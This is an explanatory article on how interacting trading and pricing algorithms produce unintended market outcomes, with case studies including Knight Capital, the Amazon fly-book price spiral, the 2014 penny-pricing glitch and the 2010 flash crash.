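# Emergent outcomes from interacting trading and pricing algorithms

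## Trading programs, pricing programs and outcomes nobody designed

Trading programs buy and sell securities on an exchange without a person approving each order. Pricing programs set or recommend what a seller charges, for anything from a poster to a flat. Both largely react to the latest prices, many of which come from other programs, and those programs then react to the response. The result is usually an ordinary market, but occasionally it is something that none of the programs' owners wanted or foresaw, such as the US stock market's sudden crash of 6 May 2010. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that most use of AI in capital markets extended methods that firms already had, but it listed uncertainty about how different traders' AI models could interact as one of the new risks.

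### The order book and the firms that fill it

On most modern exchanges, shares and futures contracts trade through an order book, a list of all unfilled buy and sell orders. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, estimated that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers this way. An order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. If a waiting order on the other side meets that price, the two trade at once, at the waiting order's price. If not, the new order waits in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. Traders call an order that executes at once a market order and one that waits a limit order. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

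A single order can move the price. In an example from Gould and colleagues, the bid stands at $1.50 and the ask at $1.53. A trader offers four lots at any price down to $1.47. Two lots go to buyers waiting at $1.50, one to a buyer at $1.49 and one to a buyer at $1.48. The bid is now $1.48 and the spread has grown from three cents to five, even if nothing about the asset has changed. If the trader had refused anything below $1.50, only two lots would have sold, and the other two would have joined the queue of sell orders. Liquidity is the volume of waiting buy and sell orders that lets a trade go through without moving the price much. The order book in this example has so little liquidity that four lots use up its two best bid prices.

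Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who keep buy and sell orders waiting at the same time. A market maker who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 earns three cents a unit. If the price falls before the sale, the market maker is left with stock that is losing value, perhaps bought from someone who knew more. On older markets, a few dealers did this work and everyone else had to accept their prices or not trade, whereas an order book lets anyone post a price.

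By 2010 the firms posting orders most actively were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very often and hold small positions for seconds or minutes. That January, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described them in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). They used very fast programs, placed their computers close to the exchange's own, cancelled many orders soon after sending them, and tried to end the day owning almost nothing. Estimates of their share of US stock trading varied widely but typically came to half or more. A firm making markets in this way might cancel 90% of its orders, often within a second. Such firms had largely replaced the specialists on the exchange floor without taking on their formal duties to the market. The SEC therefore asked for comment, less than four months before the crash, on whether the firms'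 orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed".

### Three ways for a program to set a price

The simplest pricing program is a repricer, which changes a seller's price automatically, usually by a fixed rule tied to rivals' prices. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), a criminal charge over posters sold on Amazon, describes software that collects competitors' prices for a product and applies rules set by the seller. A rule might be "one cent below the cheapest rival, but never below $12". The program does not estimate what customers will pay or search for the most profitable price.

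A learning program starts with a goal, usually profit, and develops its own pricing rule by trying prices and recording what each one earns. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that sellers across broad parts of the economy increasingly rely on such programs, many of which are far simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI.

Other programs recommend prices from pooled data. A supplier collects information from many sellers, including some that isn't public, and sends each seller a suggested price. Competing sellers then share a supplier, and perhaps each other's private figures, in addition to what their programs can observe from outside.

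### The competitive price and the monopoly price

A Quanta Magazine article opens with a town that has two widget merchants. They compete until their profits are small, though both would earn more if they raised prices together. Some invented numbers illustrate why they don't. Suppose that a widget costs either merchant $10 to supply. Each merchant sells 34 widgets a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of the other's price. Some customers therefore switch to the cheaper shop, but not all of them.

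| Price at A | Price at B | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $22 | $144 | $144 |
| $19 | $22 | $162 | $108 |
| $19 | $18 | $126 | $136 |
| $18 | $18 | $128 | $128 |

The merchants' combined profit is highest, at $288, when both charge $22. This is the monopoly price, the one a single owner of both shops would choose. But merchant A can earn more for itself by cutting its price to $19. Its sales rise from 12 widgets to 18, and its profit rises from $144 to $162 at B's expense. B's most profitable response in whole dollars is $18. A then cuts to $18 too, because staying at $19 would earn it $2 less.

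The price cutting stops at $18. With the rival at that price, a merchant who moves a dollar in either direction makes $126 instead of $128. This is the competitive price, which economists also call the one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Here it is well above the $10 that a widget costs, because some customers stay with the more expensive shop. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

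Undercutting is so tempting here because the table covers only one round. Merchants who compete every day can answer a price cut today with their own tomorrow, and expecting that response may be enough to deter the first cut. Economists use the term tacit collusion for rivals keeping prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects undercutting to be punished. Whether learning programs can arrive at tacit collusion without being instructed to is a large and separate question.

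### When an outcome is emergent

Gould and colleagues class the order book as a complex system, one in which "complicated global phenomena emerge as a result of the local interactions" of many traders. That is true but very broad, since it covers nearly everything that happens on an exchange. A narrower notion is needed to separate the odd episodes from plain accidents and plain conspiracies. An emergent outcome, in the sense that matters here, is a joint result of several interacting programs that passes three tests:

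1. Nobody designed any of the programs to produce it.
2. None of the programs would produce it alone.
3. Each program's rule was reasonable for its owner.

The word "alone" can't be taken literally, because no program can trade or compete without somebody on the other side. A sensible way to apply the test is to keep one program, replace the rest with ordinary traders or with shops whose prices don't change, and see whether the outcome persists. Suppose merchant A's repricer goes a dollar below the rival's price but stops at $18. Against a shop that always charges $22, it settles at $21. It drops to $18 only if merchant B runs a similar program. Neither owner bought the software in order to sell at $18 alongside an equally cheap rival. The drop to $18 therefore passes all three tests, and it benefits buyers, so an outcome can be emergent under this definition without being harmful.

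Reasonableness is the loosest of the tests. A rule can serve its owner well on every normal day and badly on a rare one. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that trading programs had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse. The economist Oliver Linton argued that feedback loops between trading programs can intensify even inside well-intentioned systems of control, according to an event summary by the Financial Markets Group, a research centre at the London School of Economics. For example, a market maker's program may withdraw its orders when prices move sharply, which protects its owner from buying into a fall. If many such programs withdraw together, few orders are left to stop the fall.

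A rule counts as reasonable here if it made sense for its owner, given what the owner had grounds to expect, even if it was bad for the market or unlawful. One could object that a rule that fails under stress was never reasonable. That objection has some force, and the line between reasonable and unreasonable is a matter of degree.

### Knight Capital: one firm's fault

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones, sent them to market, and used a counter to track when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to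 another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

Seven years later the firm was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code for its order router's eight servers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one server, and nobody checked. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders that it should have treated as complete.

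The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and having sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not have. While looking for the cause, its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

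This outcome passes one of the three tests, because nobody designed it, but fails the other two. The faulty router's trades required counterparties, but not ones that behaved unusually, and a market full of patient human traders would also have filled its orders. The router was also not following a reasonable rule, since sending orders for a customer whose order is already full benefits nobody.

The damage spread beyond the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and other traders got better or worse prices as a result. But the cause was in one firm's system, and the firm could have applied the remedies by itself. The SEC noted that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. The wider damage makes the episode easy to confuse with an emergent one, in which reasonable programs interact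 badly and there may be no faulty part to find.

### Topkins: an agreement carried out by software

David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's site for outside sellers. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged him with price-fixing. According to the charge, he and people at rival firms discussed the prices of certain posters between September 2013 and January 2014, and agreed to raise and maintain them. They then agreed to use specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. Topkins wrote the code that made his company's pricing software apply the agreement, and the conspirators shared price and sales information to check that everyone was keeping to it.

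In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the two sides agreed that the affected sales came to $575,000, and the department agreed to recommend a $20,000 fine. These sums were small, but the case drew attention because the head of the antitrust division, in the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, called it the division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce. A British seller, Trod Limited, pleaded guilty in the same investigation in 2016. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* records that Trod's former director, Daniel Aston, pleaded guilty in 2019 after being arrested in Spain and received a six-month sentence.

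Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI and Antitrust* (2023) explains that the software looked for the lowest price in the market and that the conspirators then priced slightly below it. Undercutting should push prices down, but a parallel British case suggests how the conspirators kept them up. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Trod and another poster seller, GB eye, had agreed from 2011 to 2015 not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. According to the CMA's decision, the agreement applied only where no third seller was cheaper. Both firms set their repricing software to follow it, so they could still compete with other sellers without undercutting each other. The CMA's *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing* reproduces an internal GB eye email in which the stated aim was to "put prices up and share the sales". The CMA fined Trod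 £163,371, and GB eye avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

It took at least two sellers to hold these prices up, so no single program would have done it alone. But the conspirators had adopted their algorithms for exactly this purpose, so the prices were not an emergent outcome. In the widget merchants' case, a program that holds merchant A at $22 gives up the $162 it could earn by undercutting, and leaves A with $108 if B undercuts first. In a single round, such a rule makes sense only for an owner who has some reason to trust the rival, and the poster sellers had each other's word. Without the conversations and emails, the same high prices would be much harder to classify. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow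 Bridge Decision*, the department alleged that using the product likely aligned the landlords' pricing and so reduced competition among them. That allegation does not settle whether the rents were an emergent outcome by the three tests.

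## Price spirals between simple rules: the $23.7 million book

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon Marketplace raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million, apparently by accident and without any contact with each other. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, learned of the listings when a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. As Eisen recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping. He first thought this was a joke, but both sellers were established businesses with thousands of recent customer ratings.

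The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept tracking the prices, from 8 to 18 April according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The two prices were therefore almost equal until bordeebook raised its price to 27% above profnath's.

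### Why a seller would use either rule

Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one on the page by a small margin. If a rival charged $10.00, Profnath's rule would set a price of $9.98.

Bordeebook's rule kept its copy priced above the other one, which would seem to discourage sales. Eisen considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with far more good ratings, but he thought this was risky to rely on if the seller had the book in stock. He thought it more likely that bordeebook did not have the book. He inferred that it had copied another seller's listing and planned to buy that copy if an order came in, so it needed a price well above the rival's to cover the purchase and leave a profit. The bookseller Dan Gregory described another motive in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011). Some sellers who know little about their books set prices above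 everyone else's, hoping that buyers will take the higher price as a sign of a better copy. Either motive gives a multiplier above 1, so the spiral does not depend on which is right.

The episode passes all three tests for an emergent outcome. First, neither seller wanted a price that no customer would pay. Second, neither program would have caused a spiral against a fixed price. Profnath's would have settled at $134.74 against a shop that always charged $134.97, and bordeebook's at $134.97 against one that always charged $106.23. Third, each rule made commercial sense, assuming the other seller's price reflected someone's judgement of the book's worth. The third test is the weak point because neither seller had set a sensible upper limit. That was careless, though a missing limit does no harm until a rival's price starts to spiral.

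### How ten rounds reached $23.7 million

A full round, in which each seller reprices once, multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 and then by 1.270589, an increase of about 27%. On the day of the discovery, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. One round raises that to about $2.79 million and a second to about $3.54 million, the prices Eisen saw the next day. Ten rounds raise it to $23.7 million, the peak he recorded on 18 April.

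Nobody recorded where the spiral began, but running the same calculation backwards gives a rough timeline. If bordeebook's price started near $135, it needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million. At one round a day, that is roughly six weeks in which neither seller stepped in. The price would have stayed below $1,000 for the first week or so, which is high for a textbook but not a clear sign of a broken program.

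### When prices explode, shrink or settle

Eisen found that this kind of spiral requires the product of the two factors to be greater than 1. Even if one seller always undercuts its rival by 10%, both prices rise if the rival adds 20%, because 0.9 times 1.2 is 1.08. If the rival adds only 5%, the product is 0.945 and both prices fall towards zero.

Many rules also add or subtract a fixed amount. Suppose the first seller charges *a* times the rival's price plus *c* dollars, and the second charges *b* times the first seller's price plus *d* dollars. One round changes the second seller's price from *p* to *ab* × *p* + (*bc* + *d*). If *ab* is above 1 and the fixed amounts are zero or positive, the price grows without limit. If *ab* is below 1 and the sellers add fixed amounts, the price settles at (*bc* + *d*) / (1 − *ab*), whatever the starting price.

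In an invented example, a discounter charges 80% of a bookshop's price, and the bookshop charges the midpoint between the discounter's price and the $30 cover price. The bookshop's price is therefore half the discounter's price plus $15. The two multipliers, 0.8 and 0.5, have a product of 0.4, so the bookshop's price settles at 15 / (1 − 0.4), or $25, and the discounter's at $20.

| Round | Bookshop's price, starting at $100 | Bookshop's price, starting at $10 |
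|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $55.00 | $19.00 |
| 2 | $37.00 | $22.60 |
| 3 | $29.80 | $24.04 |
| 4 | $26.92 | $24.62 |
| 5 | $25.77 | $24.85 |

Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to $25, so even a badly wrong starting price soon stops mattering. The prices converge because the $30 cover price ties the bookshop's rule to something other than the rival's price.

Even when a price levels off, it can do so at an absurd level. If bordeebook had added a flat $30 to profnath's price instead of 27%, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would have been 0.9983, just below 1. The book's price would have risen by almost $30 a day at first and levelled off at about $17,600 after years of daily rounds.

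When the product is exactly 1, the fixed amounts determine whether prices rise or fall. Two sellers who each go one cent below the other have multipliers of 1, and their prices fall by two cents a round until something stops them. Gregory, who priced his own stock by hand, observed that most used-book prices on Amazon fell quickly in this way, often to a penny, and only occasionally jumped very high. High-volume sellers could sell books for a penny because they made their profit on the shipping charge.

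### The penny prices of December 2014

On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site fell to one penny, including mattresses, headphones and games. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, repricing software from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Feedvisor, a competitor, estimated that about 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items were affected, as reported in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*.

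The RepricerExpress glitch looks like the fly book's price spiral in reverse. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described it, without giving a source, as a "self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny. The company itself said, in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, that a problem with RepricerExpress had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon". An email to clients, reproduced in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), called it "an issue with our software".

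Other evidence also favours an error by the supplier. RepricerExpress was supposed never to go below a seller's minimum price, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* noted that the software had somehow ignored this safeguard. A price war between working copies of the program would have stopped at those minimums. A price war also makes the speed of the fall hard to explain. Two programs that each undercut the other by 1% need more than 900 cuts to bring a £100 item down to a penny, or one every four seconds for an hour, whereas the repricers that Gregory had described in 2011 changed prices several times a day. Steeper cuts would take less time, and two days after the fault the company had still not said what caused it, so some interaction between sellers can't be excluded. But most likely one supplier's program failed, as Knight Capital's order router did, and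 the failure affected many sellers at once because they all relied on that program.

### Why the cheap goods did the damage

Buyers could ignore the $23 million price of *The Making of a Fly* because the same page listed used copies from $35.54. The two sellers lost at most the sales they would have made at a normal price. Underpricing can be more harmful, because strangers can buy an item in bulk before the seller notices the price. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of his penny prices when a competitor telephoned him, and had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. Another trader found that one customer had ordered 59 mobile phones at a penny each. Both spoke to the Guardian for *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*.

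Amazon cancelled most of the orders. Sellers who stored their goods in Amazon's warehouses lost the most, because Amazon packed and shipped their orders without waiting for them. More than £30,000 of Le Corre's orders already counted as dispatched when he took his shop offline. The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59. Amazon would not compensate such sellers and referred them to the software company, according to Derry Daily's *DERRY COMPANY IN MORE TROUBLE OVER 1P AMAZON PRICING ERROR* (2014).

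Buyers can act even faster than that. In an undated forum post titled *URGENT*, a trader listed as Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C described pricing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to check Amazon's fees, and selling 30 units.

A runaway price does less harm when buyers have an alternative and the price is too high to take seriously. A runaway price for a medicine with two suppliers would hurt people who needed it that day, and a seller whose repricing algorithm raises prices only modestly can profit from customers who still pay.

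### A person, a floor or a ceiling

A person seems to have ended the fly-book spiral. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. One seller's correction brought both prices down because the other program followed profnath's price whether or not it was sensible. Kent Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price climbing again, to $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers do not produce that figure from the reset prices, so somebody had probably changed a setting.

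A price ceiling, the highest price a program may set, or a floor, the lowest, can stop a spiral without anyone watching. Had bordeebook set a ceiling of $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's would have stopped at $199.66. Neither price would have returned to normal until somebody looked, which is why Alex Hern, in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools* (2012), suggested an upper bound that alerts a person. In a downward spiral between two undercutters, the seller with the higher floor stops first and the other stays just below that floor.

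The 2014 fault showed a weakness in this protection, because the sellers' floors were inside the program that failed. Amazon had a separate check that sellers could turn off. By January 2014 it was deactivating listings whose prices looked far too high or too low, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* (2014). The week before the penny prices, Amazon had told British sellers that it would end the blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. From then on, according to RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*, sellers could set a minimum and maximum for each product on Amazon itself, and Amazon's default error rules would cover any product without them. Sellers must set limits in the repricer as well, according to the help page *Potential pricing errors* from Repricer.com, the name under which RepricerExpress now trades. Amazon's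 own free repricer also works between a minimum and a maximum that the seller chooses, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experimental study of such tools.

A fault at another supplier, Informed Repricer, gives some idea of how much a working price floor limits losses. In April 2018 a small code change left its program unable to tell when a user had already won the Buy Box, the spot on an Amazon product page from which most shoppers buy. The program kept cutting the price to win a position the seller already held. According to the company's account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), the cuts affected about 200 users and stopped at each seller's minimum price. Engineers needed three patches over five days to fix the fault, whereas in 2014, without a working floor, some sellers' stock sold out within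 an hour.

### Later incidents

Well-documented spirals between repricers are rare, perhaps because an overpriced book that doesn't sell harms no one who would complain. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) describes a possible case from December 2022, another runaway price on Amazon. One commenter suggested that two sellers might each have listed a book that neither owned, each planning to buy it from the other and adding 10%. The price would then rise 21% each time both repriced, and there might be no copy for sale. Nobody confirmed the cause. The pricing failures that reach the news are more often one firm's mistake. In August 2026, for example, shoppers rushed to buy Jack Daniel's drinks at 80% off from the Australian retailer Coles. Its website and app crashed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026).

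An incident on Amazon's British site involved several repricers but probably no spiral. In an undated forum thread started by Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, traders reported that Amazon's data feed had begun to show a delivery charge, often £4.49, on goods that it delivered free. Repricers compare totals including delivery, so they subtracted the false charge from the item's price. Users of at least two competing repricers, Repricer.com and Informed, described the same cuts. Minimum prices apparently gave little protection, because the programs checked them against the inflated total. One trader responded by adding £4.49 to every minimum price.

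Each program would have made that first cut even if no rival had moved, so the common cause was bad data. Undercutting may have lowered some prices further. In *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, another thread about the incident, a trader using a third repricer, BQool, reported more than 300 sales, with £6 items selling for 67p. The £4.49 charge alone does not explain that £5.33 drop.

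## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already more than 4% below the previous day's close, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash involved more than 15,000 accounts in one futures market alone and its steepest part lasted under five minutes, whereas the price spiral in *The Making of a Fly* involved two programs and took weeks. A few shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and ended the day 348 points down.

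The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a report that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of the report's summary. Later studies mostly accept the report's sequence of events, even where they dispute its explanation.

### Few buyers by mid-afternoon

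Trading opened to bad news about Europe's debt crisis, and the cost of insuring Greek government bonds against default rose. At about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, was up 22.5%.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Someone who sells an E-mini gains if the index falls, so fund managers sell it to protect against losses on shares they own. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that afternoon. All E-minis trade in a single electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and their price tends to move before share prices do.

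*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that waiting buy orders in that book fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40. It is a speech by one of the SEC staff who investigated the crash. But the orders closest to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow. Most of the buy orders that disappeared were at lower prices, so a trader who watched only the best prices would have had little warning.

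### An order tied to volume

At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Each minute, the firm's selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", with no lowest acceptable price and no minimum time in which to finish. The staff report did not name the firm.

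Such a rule is usually a cautious way to sell, because it sells slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one, on the assumption that a busy market has more buyers. Waddell & Reed had sold at least as many contracts in a day once before, within the previous year. That time it combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

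High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning that they accepted the prices of waiting buyers instead of posting an offer and waiting. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume. The selling program sold faster as volume rose, but much of that volume came from contracts changing hands repeatedly, not from more people wanting to keep them. The regulators' staffs concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile.

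### An illustration of the volume loop

The program's own sales added to the volume it followed. A simplified example shows when this feedback makes sales grow faster and faster. All the numbers in the example except the 9% are invented.

Suppose each contract the program sells is then resold *m* times. Each sale adds 1 + *m* contracts to that minute's volume, and the program sells 9% of this in the next minute, so its sales are multiplied by 0.09(1 + *m*) each minute. If *m* is 5, the factor is 0.54 and the effect dies away. If *m* is above about 10, the factor exceeds 1, which was also the threshold in the fly-book spiral, and the program's own sales make it sell more each minute.

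Suppose other people also trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. The program sells 900 contracts in the first minute. In each later minute it sells 900 contracts, plus 0.09(1 + *m*) times the number it sold in the previous minute.

| Minute | Contracts sold if *m* = 1 | Contracts sold if *m* = 5 | Contracts sold if *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
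| 3 | 1,091 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 1,097 | 1,867 | 6,313 |
| 6 | 1,098 | 1,908 | 8,286 |

Sales level off at about 1,100 contracts a minute if *m* is 1 and at about 1,960 if *m* is 5. If *m* is 12, they keep growing until the order is complete.

Waddell & Reed's program sped up as it sold. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the market reached its low, about 2,600 a minute, and then sold the other 40,000 at about 7,000 a minute. That fits a self-feeding loop, but it also fits a program that was following volume produced by other traders. The ratio of total volume to the program's sales can't be used to distinguish the two, because when a program sells 9% of the volume, about eleven contracts are traded for each one it sells, whatever caused the trading. The true value of *m* that afternoon is unknown.

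### Fourteen seconds, then a five-second pause

From 2:41 to the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis, which had become cheap. At the same time they sold SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, or the individual shares in the index. This gave the futures market some of the buyers it lacked, but it spread the fall to the stock market, where SPY also fell about 3%.

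Then the high-frequency traders began to trade mostly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. The E-mini lost another 1.7% in those seconds, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the book, about 1% of the morning's total.

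At 2:45:28 the exchange's Stop Logic system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic is designed to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. If there are few buy orders, one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and so on. The system pauses trading when these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price.

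When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling during the recovery until about 2:51.

### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had turned upwards. Many firms that supply liquidity in shares had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far. When prices hit those limits, the systems paused, and people had to decide whether to restart them.

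Berman said that when SEC staff interviewed these firms over the summer, the firms talked about uncertainty rather than the technical conflicts between exchanges that the investigators had expected. Prices had moved so fast that traders suspected faulty data, which would have made trading unsafe. Many did not want to trade even if the data were right. Some had reached their own limits on risk or losses. Others feared that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only half of a deal, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

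Some firms posted wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew altogether. At the same time, more orders reached the exchanges. Brokers' trading partners, which normally fill many small investors' orders themselves, began sending most of them to the public market. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop orders, and few buyers were left to fill them.

When real buy orders run out, a market sell order trades against whatever is left in the book. In some shares this was a stub quote, a price such as one cent that a market maker posts only because the rules require it to quote something. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to an account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company, fell in stages. Berman pointed out that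 it was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, when almost 500,000 shares changed hands. He found it telling that the whole market could not produce about $25 million to buy the shares at a 23% discount.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about two billion shares changed hands, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled those trades that evening. Smaller deviations stood, so an investor who had sold at 50% below the 2:40 price, for example, had to accept the loss.

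### What the 16 busiest accounts did

By the time the staff report appeared, many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, could test this with confidential data on every regular E-mini trade during market hours from 3 to 6 May. The data included the buyer's and seller's account numbers and showed which side had traded aggressively. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the staff report drew on their early results.

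On 6 May, 15,422 accounts traded E-minis. The market had no official market makers, so the researchers looked for accounts that had acted like them over the previous three days, buying and selling throughout the day but never holding much. They found 195. They called the 16 that traded far more often than the rest High Frequency Traders, and the other 179 Market Makers. The 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

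The researchers then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second:

Δ*y*<sub>t</sub> = α + φΔ*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + δ*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + Σβ<sub>i</sub>Δ*p*<sub>t−i</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

*y* is the number of contracts the group holds, and Δ*y* is the change in that number over one second. Δ*p* is the price change in the current second and in each of the 20 before it, measured in ticks, the smallest steps in which the price can move. The coefficient δ measures how fast the group sells off its holdings, and β<sub>0</sub> measures how it trades in the same second that the price moves. The remaining terms are a constant (α), any carry-over from the previous second's trading (φ) and what the equation leaves unexplained (ε).

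On the three normal days δ was −0.005 for the High Frequency Traders, so they got rid of about 0.5% of their holdings each second, which would halve a position in about 140 seconds. Their β<sub>0</sub> was about 32, so they bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than in a second when it did not move, and they sold when it fell. The Market Makers had a β<sub>0</sub> of about −14, so they bought as the price fell, as a traditional dealer would.

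While prices were falling, only one of the High Frequency Traders' coefficients for these relationships differed detectably from its usual value. The Market Makers' behaviour changed, and over the whole day they reduced their holdings about twice as fast as before. Neither group could have absorbed Waddell & Reed's order. Over the four days, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500.

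High-frequency traders could still make the fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues give an example in which buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders see that the price is about to drop, sell 100 contracts to those last buyers, and immediately offer to buy at 999.75, one tick lower. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that price and make $1,250. Slower market makers lose money because they bought just before the drop, and over time they respond by holding fewer contracts.

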